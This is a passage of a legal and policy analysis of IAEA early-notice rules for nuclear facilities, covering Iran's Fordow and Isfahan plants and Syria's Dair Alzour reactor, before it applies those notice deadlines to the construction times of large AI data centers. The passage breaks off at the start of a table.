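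Pierre Goldschmidt, who had run the IAEA's safeguards department, took a stricter view in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009), published a month before the Legal Adviser's statement. He lists as a clear case of non-compliance a state that has agreed to modified Code 3.1 starting to build a nuclear plant without telling the IAEA. Fordow would meet this test, but Darkhovin would not because construction had not begun there. Goldschmidt accepts that the Board may decline to make a finding when the circumstances don't warrant one.

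### The response to Fordow

ElBaradei told CNN-India at the end of September 2009 that Iran had been "on the wrong side of the law", according to the Mail & Guardian. In his formal report in November, he used milder language, describing the late notice as inconsistent with Iran's obligations under the Subsidiary Arrangements. The Legal Adviser had used the same wording in March for the missed deadlines. ElBaradei also avoided the argument over when Iran had decided to build. He wrote that Iran was late even if it decided in the second half of 2007, because the modified code was still in force then.

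Ford calls this wording "an international bureaucrat's way of saying" that Iran had violated its safeguards obligations. That describes the facts fairly, but the wording mattered because it left open whether Iran had breached the safeguards agreement itself.

The Board's resolution of 27 November is attached to Ban (2009), *Letter dated 7 December 2009 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President*. The Board used the word "breach" only for Iran's failure to suspend enrichment as the Security Council had ordered. It called the late notice "inconsistent with its obligations under the Subsidiary Arrangements" and added that it "does not contribute to the building of confidence". The Board urged Iran to stop construction at Fordow, apply the modified code, and explain the plant's purpose and history. It also called on Iran to confirm that it had not decided to build any other undeclared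 plant.

The Board asked the Director General to send the resolution to the Security Council. The resolution contained no new finding of non-compliance, so this was not a new referral over Fordow.

### The finding on Syria

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. American officials later said it was a nearly finished reactor for producing plutonium, built to a North Korean design. Syria said the building was not nuclear. It let inspectors visit in June 2008 and then refused to discuss the site substantively.

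Yukiya Amano, who succeeded ElBaradei in December 2009, gave Syria about another year to cooperate. Meanwhile, his staff looked for evidence to check the American intelligence and found some in French satellite radar data (Hibbs 2011, *Problems Facing Syria's Referral to the UN Security Council*). In May 2011, Amano told the Board that the building was "very likely" a reactor. His safeguards experts were virtually certain, but cautious IAEA lawyers added the qualifier (Hibbs 2011, *The IAEA and Syria*).

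The IAEA Board's resolution of 9 June, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), went much further than its resolution on Fordow. The Board found that Syria's undeclared construction of a reactor and its failure to provide design information under Code 3.1 "are a breach of Articles 41 and 42" of Syria's safeguards agreement. It also found that both constituted non-compliance, and it reported Syria to the Security Council.

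Seventeen members voted for the resolution, six voted against it, eleven abstained and one was absent. It needed only a simple majority of those voting for or against, so it passed with the support of fewer than half of the Board's 35 members. Russia and China voted no. As permanent members of the Security Council, they could block any action there, and Hibbs predicted at the time that they would. He also reports that some members thought the case would have been stronger if Amano had first asked for a special inspection and Syria had refused.

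Syria resolved the matter only after its government fell in December 2024. *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the new authorities gave inspectors access and that the IAEA found about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal, mostly in fuel rods. The agency again concluded that the building was very likely a reactor, and that Syria had made the fuel for it. On 9 September 2026 the Board decided by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance. Syria should have declared the uranium too, so the missing design information had been a sign of a much larger omission.

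### Why the Board treated similar failures differently

The Board had dealt with cases of missing design information before. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had carried out small undeclared experiments, some of them in enrichment, and the IAEA found that the country had never reported the design of the enrichment facilities. The next year the IAEA reported that Egypt had failed to provide design information for two facilities, along with other omissions. Goldschmidt considers that both countries were in non-compliance, but in each case the Board only endorsed a summary by its chairman.

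| Case | Missing design information | Conduct after discovery | Board's response to these failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2004 | Enrichment facilities | Disclosed the experiments itself and cooperated | Chairman's summary, no finding |
| Egypt, 2005 | A pilot plant and a radioisotope facility | Cooperated and took corrective action | Chairman's summary, no finding |
| Iran, 2009 | Fordow and Darkhovin | Admitted inspectors to Fordow, left questions unanswered | Critical resolution, no new finding |
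| Syria, 2011 | Reactor at Dair Alzour | Refused to cooperate for almost three years | Finding of breach and non-compliance |

The plants themselves do not explain the difference between Iran and Syria. An enrichment plant and a plutonium reactor can both make material for bombs. Each state had kept its plant secret, and neither plant was finished. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), Amano's report to the Board that May, says the first information about Dair Alzour described a reactor that was not yet operational.

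The legal dispute over the code explains some of the difference between the Iranian and Syrian cases. Iran could argue that notice on Fordow wasn't yet due, because its letter came well before the deadline under the 180-day rule. Syria never argued about the deadline because it denied that the building was a reactor. The Board did not specify which version of Code 3.1 it was applying to Syria. In 2009 the IAEA had called Iran the only state with significant nuclear activities that was not applying the modified version. This suggests that Syria was bound by the modified version, although its declared program may have been too small to count. If the old version applied, Syria would have been late only if fuel was due to arrive in less than 180 days. That is possible for a reactor so close to completion, but the resolution gives no date for the fuel.

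But the Board had rejected Iran's legal argument in 2009, so it could have called the late notice on Fordow a breach of Article 42. Two other differences probably mattered more. Iran let inspectors into Fordow five weeks after disclosing the plant, whereas Syria left the IAEA with no other way to make progress. Iran had also been in non-compliance since 2005, and the Security Council was already imposing sanctions, so a second finding against Iran would have added little, whereas Syria was brought to the Council by a first finding.

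Diplomacy may also have been a reason. In the Fordow resolution, the Board praised ElBaradei's proposal to supply fuel for a research reactor in Tehran and stressed its commitment to a negotiated solution, which a new finding could have made harder to reach.

These reasons make it understandable that the two states were treated differently, but they are a poor basis for classifying a missed deadline differently. If Syria's failure under Code 3.1 breached its safeguards agreement, it is hard to see why Iran's failure at Fordow didn't. The Board's 2011 reading is better, at least for a plant that a state has deliberately hidden, because it reflects the link in Article 42 between the agreement and the agreed time limits.

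### Whether consequences should be automatic

Goldschmidt wants to take some of this choice away from the Board. Under his proposal, whenever the Director General sends the Board a special report on one country's safeguards problems, the Board would treat it as a report of non-compliance unless the Director General wrote otherwise. The Board could still decline to make a formal finding, but it could no longer avoid the question because the report didn't use the word "non-compliance". Iran has used that argument, claiming that its 2006 referral was illegal because the inspectors had never concluded it was non-compliant.

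His best evidence that reporting need not be a punishment is Libya, which gave up a secret weapons program in December 2003. The Board found Libya in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only", and the Council's president welcomed Libya's cooperation. The United States eased its sanctions a month later. If the Board reported every serious case this way, a report would carry less stigma and members would have less reason to fight over it.

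Delay can also give a country time to build. In a November 2002 speech quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2018), ElBaradei called for "zero tolerance" of non-compliance in all cases. The Board did not report Iran until more than three years later, and Ford writes that in this time Natanz went from "a hole in the ground" to a working enrichment plant.

The Board did gain something by waiting. In late 2003 Iran agreed to sign the Additional Protocol and suspend enrichment, on the understanding that Britain, France and Germany would not press for a referral at the November Board meeting. Under an automatic rule, the three countries could not have offered this. But the bargain did not last. In the summer of 2004 Iran told the IAEA that it intended to resume enrichment-related work.

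Carlson thinks Goldschmidt is too rigid. He prefers published guidelines, which would make the Board more predictable without forcing it to refer trivial cases to the UN Security Council. Hibbs warns that a government could use even a precise definition as a guide to how far it can go. Findlay, in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, concludes that no case so far has followed the written procedure, and that skillful diplomacy has mattered more than any formula.

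Another worry is that the Secretariat would soften its reports if it knew they had automatic effects. Goldschmidt thinks this is unlikely, because the Secretariat would be disgraced if a problem it had played down turned out to be a secret program. The Syrian case suggests he is a little too confident. That report had no automatic effect, but the lawyers still used "very likely" for a conclusion that the experts considered almost certain.

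Automatic punishment is much harder to defend than automatic reporting. *The Promise and Problems of Security Council “Automaticity”* (Ford, 2009) discusses a plan by Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, for a state that refuses to correct a serious breach. The Security Council would suspend the state's foreign trade in the third week, impose a blockade in the seventh and take military action in the ninth. Ford shares Ramberg's frustration with Russian and Chinese vetoes but doubts that the permanent members would ever give up their control over such decisions. If an IAEA finding could start a war, governments would also dispute findings even more bitterly than they do now.

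Ford also notes that a penalty achieves little if a state can escape it by correcting the breach that inspectors found. This is a serious problem for late notice, because the obvious correction is to give the notice. Iran did so at Fordow by sending its letter and admitting inspectors, and it kept the plant. Goldschmidt's other proposals would have a more lasting effect. A standing Security Council resolution would automatically give the IAEA wider inspection powers in any state that the Board found in non-compliance, and would require a state that did not cooperate fully to suspend enrichment for a time. Ford thought the Council might accept the inspection powers, but he did not expect it to adopt them soon.

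## Iran's notice obligation from 2010 to 2026

In June 2010 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to apply modified Code 3.1. Until then the IAEA had relied on Iran's acceptance of the code in 2003, which Iran said it had suspended in 2007. The Council's order lapsed in January 2016, and governments disagree about whether it came back into force in September 2025.

### The Security Council's order

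The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1929 on 9 June 2010 by twelve votes to two, with Russia and China in favor. In paragraph 5 it decided that Iran must comply with its safeguards agreement without reservation, "including through the application of modified Code 3.1". It also sided with the IAEA on the 2007 letter, reaffirming that the code "cannot be amended or changed unilaterally by Iran" and noting that the agreement has no mechanism for suspending the code.

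From June 2010, Iran had to apply the modified code even if it had validly returned to the 180-day rule in 2007. The Council had ordered it to do so, and UN members must carry out the Council's decisions, which take priority over their other treaty obligations. The Council's reading of Article 39 doesn't settle whether the 2007 return was valid, because the Council is not a court.

Iran called the Council's resolutions illegal, and the order had little visible effect. Iran kept delaying its answers to the IAEA's questions about the ten enrichment plants it had announced.

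### The 2015 deal

In July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union. It accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. In an annex, Iran agreed to notify the IAEA that it would "fully implement the Modified Code 3.1" for "as long as the Safeguards Agreement remains in force". This commitment to early notice had no fixed end date, unlike many of the deal's limits, such as the 15-year cap on the level of enrichment.

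In the deal, Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally and to seek its ratification, but the deal does not mention ratifying the code. This counts against Iran's 2007 claim that the code needed a vote in parliament. But the paragraph containing both commitments begins by referring to the respective roles of Iran's president and parliament, and an Iranian lawyer could argue that those words cover the code too.

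Iran started applying the modified code on 16 January 2016, the day the Council's order to do so ended. The Council had endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, whose text appears in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Paragraph 7 of that resolution provided that Resolution 1929 and the other earlier resolutions would end once the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the first agreed steps. A commitment that most governments regarded as political therefore replaced the Council's binding order to apply the code.

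### The halt of February 2021

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. In December 2020, days after the killing of the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's parliament passed a law that required the government to expand enrichment. The law also required the government to end inspections that went beyond the safeguards agreement if the other side did not ease sanctions. On 15 February 2021 Iran told the IAEA that it would stop the deal's "voluntary transparency measures", which it said included modified Code 3.1. It stopped applying the code on 23 February.

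Iran had a better argument this time than in 2007. The deal recorded Iran's position that it would treat reimposed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". If the duty to give early notice came from the deal, Iran could reasonably argue that the duty ended when the United States broke the deal.

The IAEA responds that Iran's duty to give early notice dates from February 2003 and did not come from the deal. In its view, Iran only agreed in 2015 to resume giving notice. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), a report to the Board dated 27 February, the agency repeated this position to Iran in February 2024. It cited Iran's acceptance in 2003 and Article 39, as it had in 2007.

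The old argument about the 2003 letters therefore still matters. But to carry out the deal, Iran had to notify the IAEA that it would apply the modified code. If Iran did so without tying its promise to the deal, the IAEA could treat that notice as a new acceptance and would no longer need the 2003 letters.

### Whether the UN resolutions returned

Resolution 2231 contained a procedure, usually called snapback, for restoring the earlier resolutions. A state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was significant non-performance. The earlier resolutions then returned automatically after 30 days unless the Council adopted a new resolution to keep them terminated. Any permanent member that wanted them back could veto the new resolution, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

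Britain, France and Germany sent such a notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, the draft to keep the measures lifted received only four votes, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan. The IAEA's Board accepts that the procedure restored the measures. In a November 2025 resolution quoted by the IAEA, the Board noted that Resolution 1929 and five others apply from 28 September 2025 "in the same manner as they applied before" Resolution 2231.

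Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that it considers any measure based on snapback "without legal basis, null and void". Russia and China take the same view. In a joint letter with Iran dated 18 October 2025, they argued that the three European governments had no right to use snapback because those governments had not kept their own commitments or exhausted the deal's dispute procedure. Iran, Russia and China also argued that Resolution 2231 expired that day, ten years after the deal's formal adoption, and that its restrictions ended with it.

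The wording of Resolution 2231 favors the Europeans, because it requires a notification from a state in the deal and does not mention that state's own record. Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal. The United States had left it, and most Council members rejected its attempt at snapback in 2020 for that reason. The complaint about European conduct has some substance because the three governments kept sanctions in October 2023 that the deal had scheduled for removal. They had also opened the dispute procedure in January 2020, though Iran denies that they completed it. The argument about expiry fails if snapback was valid, because the old resolutions would have returned three weeks before 18 October.

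No court has ruled on the question, and Russia and China can still veto any new sanctions. For the duty to give early notice, the result is as follows:

| Period | Security Council order to apply modified Code 3.1 | What Iran did |
|---|---|---|
| June 2010 to January 2016 | In force | Kept to the 180-day rule |
| January 2016 to February 2021 | None | Applied the modified code under the 2015 deal |
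| February 2021 to September 2025 | None | Stopped applying the modified code |
| Since 28 September 2025 | In force, according to the IAEA's Board and the Western powers. Not in force, according to Iran, Russia and China | Has not resumed |

On the IAEA's reading of Article 39, the Subsidiary Arrangements obliged Iran to give early notice in all four periods, so the agency's case doesn't depend on snapback. But in Resolution 1929, the Security Council also forbade Iran to start or continue building any new enrichment plant. If snapback has put that resolution back in force, Iran may not build one even if it gives the required notice.

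### What the IAEA now reports about the code

The IAEA has hardened its language since 2009, when its Legal Adviser found that Iran's return to the old rule was inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements but hesitated to call it a breach of the safeguards agreement. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, a report of 4 June 2026, Director General Rafael Grossi writes that Iran is not applying the modified code "contrary to its NPT Safeguards Agreement". This is closer to the Board's view of Syria in 2011. The report gives no legal reasoning for the change. As in 2012, Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that doesn't apply the modified code.

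The practical complaint concerns the new reactors that Iran has announced, because the IAEA has received no early design information for any of them. In June 2023 Iran's atomic energy organization said on its website that it had chosen sites for several new power reactors and a research reactor. That November its head, Mohammad Eslami, said excavation for the main building of a planned reactor, the IR-360, would begin "in the coming days". The organization also announced that construction of the Iran Hormoz power plants was starting on the president's orders.

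Under the 180-day rule, Iran could probably wait years before sending any design information, because fuel arrives late in a reactor's construction. Under the modified code, these cases are unusually easy to judge. The president's order to start construction is as clear a decision to build as the IAEA is likely to find, and because excavation has begun, the questionnaire on the construction plans is also late.

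On 10 June 2026 the Board stressed "Iran's legal obligation to implement modified Code 3.1" in a resolution also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The vote was 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions. Using the words of Article 18 of the safeguards agreement, the Board also declared it "essential and urgent" that Iran provide design information for its facilities and give inspectors access to verify it. Such a demand gives the IAEA a basis for requesting a plant's design regardless of snapback or which version of Code 3.1 binds Iran.

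### The Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time since 2005. The finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites, not modified Code 3.1. The Board also found, under Article 19, that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. The resolution passed by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

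Iran responded the same day by announcing a new enrichment plant. It notified the IAEA of the plant, which the agency now lists as the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant. This is Iran's fourth declared enrichment plant, after two at Natanz and one at Fordow. Eslami reportedly said the site was already built and that enrichment would begin once workers had installed the centrifuges.

If Eslami was right, the notice came very late under the modified code, which required both a first notice and a full questionnaire before construction began. The IAEA cannot calculate the delay because it doesn't know when Iran made the decision. No Council order on the code was in force in June 2025, so whether the notice was late at all depends on the older dispute about the Subsidiary Arrangements.

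The notice may also have been late under the 180-day rule. The 180 days from 12 June ended on 9 December 2025, so Iran could not have brought uranium into the plant before then without breaking the rule. A plant that only lacked centrifuges might have been ready sooner. The rule also requires a completed questionnaire, which contains far more information than an announcement that a plant exists.

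The IAEA asked for immediate access, and Iran agreed. Inspectors planned to examine the design documents and check them against the plant on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the IAEA cancelled the visit. The United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The campaign had destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants by the time it ended on 24 June. The IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month.

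The targets included a network of tunnels at Isfahan. Diplomats told Reuters that they believe the plant is in those tunnels, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* reaches the same conclusion. The IAEA has not been able to confirm this. In February 2026 Iran wrote that both the plant and the tunnel complex had been "subjected to illegal military attacks". The IAEA had asked about the two in a single letter, so this answer does not show whether one is inside the other.

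The location matters because Iran also stored uranium in the tunnels. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. This would contain up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was at Isfahan. If the diplomats are right about the plant, Iran planned to install centrifuges in the same tunnels as some of the uranium best suited to further enrichment for a weapon. Satellite images have shown regular vehicle traffic at one entrance, but they cannot show what the vehicles carry.

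On 6 February 2026, the IAEA again asked for the documents and a visit. Twelve days later it offered to examine the documents somewhere else, such as the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organization in Tehran. Iran did not arrange either. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, which Reuters saw, the agency wrote that it still did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it held any nuclear material, seventeen months after Iran declared it.

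### Iran's reasons for refusing access

Iran's main reason is the danger of another attack. It told the IAEA in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the IAEA later saw damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports that Iran wrote to IAEA members in November that it had no guarantee that inspection findings would not be used in further attacks. Iran pointed out that the United States sits on the Board and was offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program.

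In 2007, Iran had also cited the risk of attack, when the United States and Israel had only threatened one. The argument is now much stronger, and Iran's fear for a plant that may have survived in a tunnel is reasonable. But Iran's notice of 12 June cannot have given Israel a precise target, because the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. An inspection would have given the IAEA the location, and Iran had agreed to one for 13 June.

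Iran also wants special rules for the bombed sites. In August 2026 Eslami said that the IAEA could not inspect them without an approved protocol for wartime conditions, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). Iran and the IAEA had already agreed on something similar in September 2025, when Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities after the 2025 attacks. Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board adopted another resolution on Iran. A request for new terms is not unreasonable, since the Cairo agreement predates the attacks of 2026, but Iran had ended that agreement before those attacks began.

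The Iranian government also denies that it is in non-compliance. In Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, attributes the alleged non-compliance to the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks cannot explain the original finding, which the Board made the day before the first attack and based on Iran's conduct since 2019. They better explain the loss of access afterwards.

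Grossi rejects the legal part of the argument. He told Iran in February 2026 that it could not make cooperation under the safeguards agreement conditional on the end of perceived threats. However, general international law can excuse a state while an outside event makes a duty materially impossible to perform. Inspecting a collapsed tunnel under bombardment might meet that test, but handing over design documents in Tehran would not, especially as Iran has done so for the Bushehr nuclear power plant. In early June 2026, during the war, the IAEA examined updated design questionnaires for all three Bushehr units and inspected the plant.

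Iran's need for secrecy remains the hardest objection for the IAEA to answer. A layout of the Isfahan plant could show an air force where to aim. Article 8 allows the drawings to stay on Iranian premises, but inspectors could still remember what they saw, and the Secretariat could still report to the Board.

### What a bare declaration is worth

The Isfahan plant appears on the IAEA's list of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, alongside reactors that inspectors have visited for decades. The declaration has some value because Iran can't deny that it planned the plant, and the IAEA can ask about it by name in every report. If Iran hadn't declared the plant, inspectors might have known nothing about it, or learned of it only from a foreign intelligence service.

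The agency cannot apply safeguards to a plant if it knows only the plant's name. It needs the layout to plan its measurements and cameras, and even its right under Article 48 to verify a plant's design is hard to use when Iran has supplied no design. Britain, France, Germany and the United States, which led the effort to report Iran to the Security Council, made much the same complaint in a joint statement published by the UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

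Iran sent a questionnaire on Fordow and admitted inspectors within weeks of disclosing the plant, and by the time of the bombing the inspectors had years of records on it. They have lost track of the uranium there since June 2025, but they know what they would be looking for. At Isfahan, they have nothing to compare with whatever they eventually find.

The case also shows a weakness in the 180-day rule, which works only if inspectors can see when nuclear material arrives, and at Isfahan they cannot. If the plant is empty, Iran can argue that it does not yet owe a questionnaire under the old rule. If uranium is already there, Iran has broken both the old rule and the new one. The IAEA would have to inspect the plant to find out which is true.

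Earlier notice might have avoided much of this. If Iran had reported the plant when it decided to build it, inspectors could have had the location and drawings well before June 2025, though they would still have lost access when the bombing began. But a government that expects an air raid has a strong motive to withhold a plant's location and drawings, the information that would have helped most.

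### The dispute in late 2026

By September 2026 the Board had put off reporting the 2025 finding to the Security Council for 15 months. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the speech introducing the four Western powers' resolution, describes each delay as a chance for Iran to change course. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran. It was the first such report in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

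The report to New York did not bring inspectors back to the bombed sites. At the Board's November meeting, Grossi said the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr. The four powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle prevented the inspectors from returning, according to The Jerusalem Post. By then the United States had been at war with Iran for nine months, talks had stalled, and speculation about new strikes was growing. Iran still had not resumed applying modified Code 3.1, and the IAEA had not seen the Isfahan plant or its design.

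## Notice rules and construction times for AI data centers

Both versions of Code 3.1 suit plants that take years to build, but a company can build an AI data center much faster. xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, says it built Colossus 1, its first large data center, in 122 days. If notice had been due 180 days before operation, the deadline would have passed before construction started.

### What governments have required or proposed

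The US government nearly adopted a notice rule for large computing sites. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquires, develops or possesses a large computing cluster, meaning many machines networked to work together. The reports were to include each cluster's location and total computing power. In September 2024 the department published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). It would have required companies to report every quarter any such cluster they were acquiring or developing, or planned to acquire or develop within the next six months.

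The first report would have been only an email. The department would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The proposal lists topics that the questions must cover, such as the results of safety tests, and all of them concern AI models. The list leaves out the location and size of the cluster, although Biden's order called for both. The department could have added questions about both.

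The rule would have applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The research institute Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centers and measures their computing capacity in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Based on the figures in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, the threshold is about 50,000 H100s if operations are counted on 8-bit numbers. An H100 is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so by that count the 100,000 H100s that xAI first installed in Memphis would have been just below the threshold. The proposal doesn't specify which count applies, though "theoretical maximum" suggests the faster one.

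Companies would also have had to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster at the first threshold, 10²⁰ operations per second, would finish a run of that size in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds, or just under twelve days, if it ran at its theoretical maximum. Real training is slower, but a government that first hears of a cluster when the company switches it on may have only weeks before the first large model is finished.

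The proposal had not become a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the department's instruction to complete it.

The EU's AI Act, which is in force, requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, or after they know that it will. Developers usually plan the size of a training run in advance, so the notice can come before training starts, but the data center may have been running for years by then. Neither the EU law nor the American proposal requires notice of a decision to build a data center.

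In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) treats the American duty to report large data centers as a first step toward a broader system. Later, auditors would receive regular reports on how companies use the largest sites, and inspectors might check that nobody has tampered with the chips. A government could refuse to let a company that did not comply accumulate advanced chips. Belfield also proposes an international agency, modelled on the IAEA, to monitor these national rules.

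*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests using satellites, electricity data, customs records and whistleblowers to find data centers that states hide in breach of an agreement. A state could respond by building underground or by putting the data center inside a power plant to disguise its electricity use. Such searches could find an unreported site, but as with Iraq's unfinished plants, the discovery would prove that notice was late only if a rule had required notice by then.

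In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to prevent the early creation of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty that would limit the size of training runs. Governments would verify the limits partly by tracking AI chips. Tracking could reveal a new data center when its chips arrive, but that may be only shortly before training starts. NVIDIA, which supplied the chips for Colossus 1, says training began there 19 days after the first rack of equipment reached the floor.

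### What local permits reveal

Companies already disclose a good deal about their data centers when they apply for local permits. Amazon plans 14 more buildings at its site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* bases the buildings' expected power capacity on an air quality permit filing from May 2026 and estimates that they will start operating in March 2028. The filing gave outsiders about 22 months' warning, even though the permit is meant to regulate emissions.

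Permits gave much less early notice in Memphis. The Greater Memphis Chamber announced xAI's project on 5 June 2024, and its *Velocity Meets Potency* (2024) described the project as still awaiting approval from several authorities. Epoch AI dates the start of construction to 24 April, six weeks before the announcement. According to Michigan Public (2024), one city council member learned of the project from the evening news on the day it was announced. That September, the gas generators at the site still had no permits.

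For its second Memphis data center, xAI put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests that the company may have done this to get approval faster. A notice rule that relied on local permits would give companies a similar reason to choose places with fewer requirements.

### How long construction takes

By late November 2026, Epoch AI covered 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. It counts construction from the first visible land clearing or building work. It considers a site operational when documents show that the site is drawing power, or when images show a finished building with its cooling and power equipment in place. Without better evidence, it assumes that operation begins 150 days after the roof is complete.

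The table uses Epoch AI's dates for the first large block of computing capacity at each site. Most of these data centers kept growing afterwards.

| Site | Construction starts | First large block operates | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | 24 April 2024 | 2 September 2024 | 131 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 28 February 2025 | 19 October 2025 | 233 |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | 31 May 2024 | 26 September 2025 | 483 |
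| New Carlisle, Indiana | 9 February 2024 | 23 June 2025 | 500 |
| Fairwater, near Atlanta | 9 April 2023 | 14 October 2025 | 919 |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | 14 July 2023 | 16 April 2026 | 1,007 |

xAI's figure of 122 days for Colossus 1 holds up fairly well. On 2 September 2024 Musk wrote that the company had brought 100,000 chips online that weekend and that "from start to finish, it was done in 122 days", as Fortune (2024) quotes him. Counting back gives a start in the first days of May, about a week after the date that Epoch AI takes from the first work on a road at the site. NVIDIA gives the same 122 days for the computer and the facility supporting it. The first 25,000 chips were running by 11 August, 109 days after Epoch AI's starting date.

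However, xAI installed the computer in a former Electrolux factory, so the 122 days do not include constructing the main building. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) says the company built the cluster "from scratch", which is true at most of the computer. xAI writes in *Our gigafactory of compute* that others had told it to expect 24 months.

The 122 days also leave out planning. According to Quartz, xAI had been making plans for the site with Memphis officials since March 2024. Fortune dates the choice of Memphis to June, but work was already under way in April, so Fortune probably mistook the announcement for the decision. The date of xAI's decision is not public. If construction began on 24 April, the talks had by then lasted between 24 and 54 days, depending on when in March they started.

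For Colossus 2, the published figures differ much more. Eliahou Ontiveros and his colleagues count about six months from xAI's purchase of a warehouse on 7 March 2025. Epoch AI counts 233 days, from the start of land clearing a week before the purchase to October, when it thinks the first cluster was running. SpaceX, which merged with xAI in February 2026, gives only 91 days in a company filing, according to *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*. If SpaceX had used Epoch AI's end date, its count would have started on 20 July, almost five months into construction. SpaceX must have started counting later than Epoch AI or stopped earlier.

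The construction time for Stargate's data center in Abilene, which OpenAI uses, depends heavily on the starting date chosen, even though the facts aren't disputed. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* counts 16 months for the first building, starting from land clearing in May 2024. The time is about a year if counted from September 2024, when workers began putting up the buildings, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The site also had a substation dating from 2022. The last two of the eight buildings probably began operating in November 2026, about 29 months after the land clearing.

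Microsoft's two sites took far longer. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* gives about two and a half years for the first pair of buildings. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* gives almost three years for the first building and assumes about two years for the next group. Microsoft also changed its plans during construction. By May 2026, workers were regrading part of the Wisconsin site for a new design with nine buildings.

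A shortage of electricity can delay a data center more than construction does. Meta began clearing land for Hyperion, its Louisiana site, in December 2024, and three of the nine buildings were complete by September 2026. But in *Meta Hyperion*, Epoch AI expects no computing there until the end of 2028, when the local utility plans to finish two gas power plants next to the site.

Another Meta site, Prometheus, began in 2017 as a conventional data center, and Meta did not repurpose it for AI until early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

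Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of just over a year to 3.6 years until a site can draw a full gigawatt, including projections for unfinished sites. GlobeSt also gives this range, but describes it as the time from construction to operation. A data center can train large models long before it reaches a gigawatt. Colossus 1 began with about 139 megawatts for its computing equipment, roughly a seventh of a gigawatt.

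Since none of these figures starts with a company's decision, each gives only a minimum for the time from decision to operation.

### The nuclear deadlines applied to data centers

Under the original Code 3.1, notice is due 180 days before nuclear material arrives. The nearest equivalent for a data center would be a deadline 180 days before it first operates. If construction takes *B* days, notice would be due *B* − 180 days after construction starts. For a 122-day build, this is −58, so the company would have to give notice 58 days before it starts building. For a two-year build of 730 days, notice would be due on day 550, about three quarters of the way through construction.

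Modified Code 3.1 also requires a full questionnaire 180 days before construction starts. Under an equivalent rule, the shortest possible time from questionnaire to operation is 180 + *B* days:

| | 122-day build | Two-year build |
|---|---|---|
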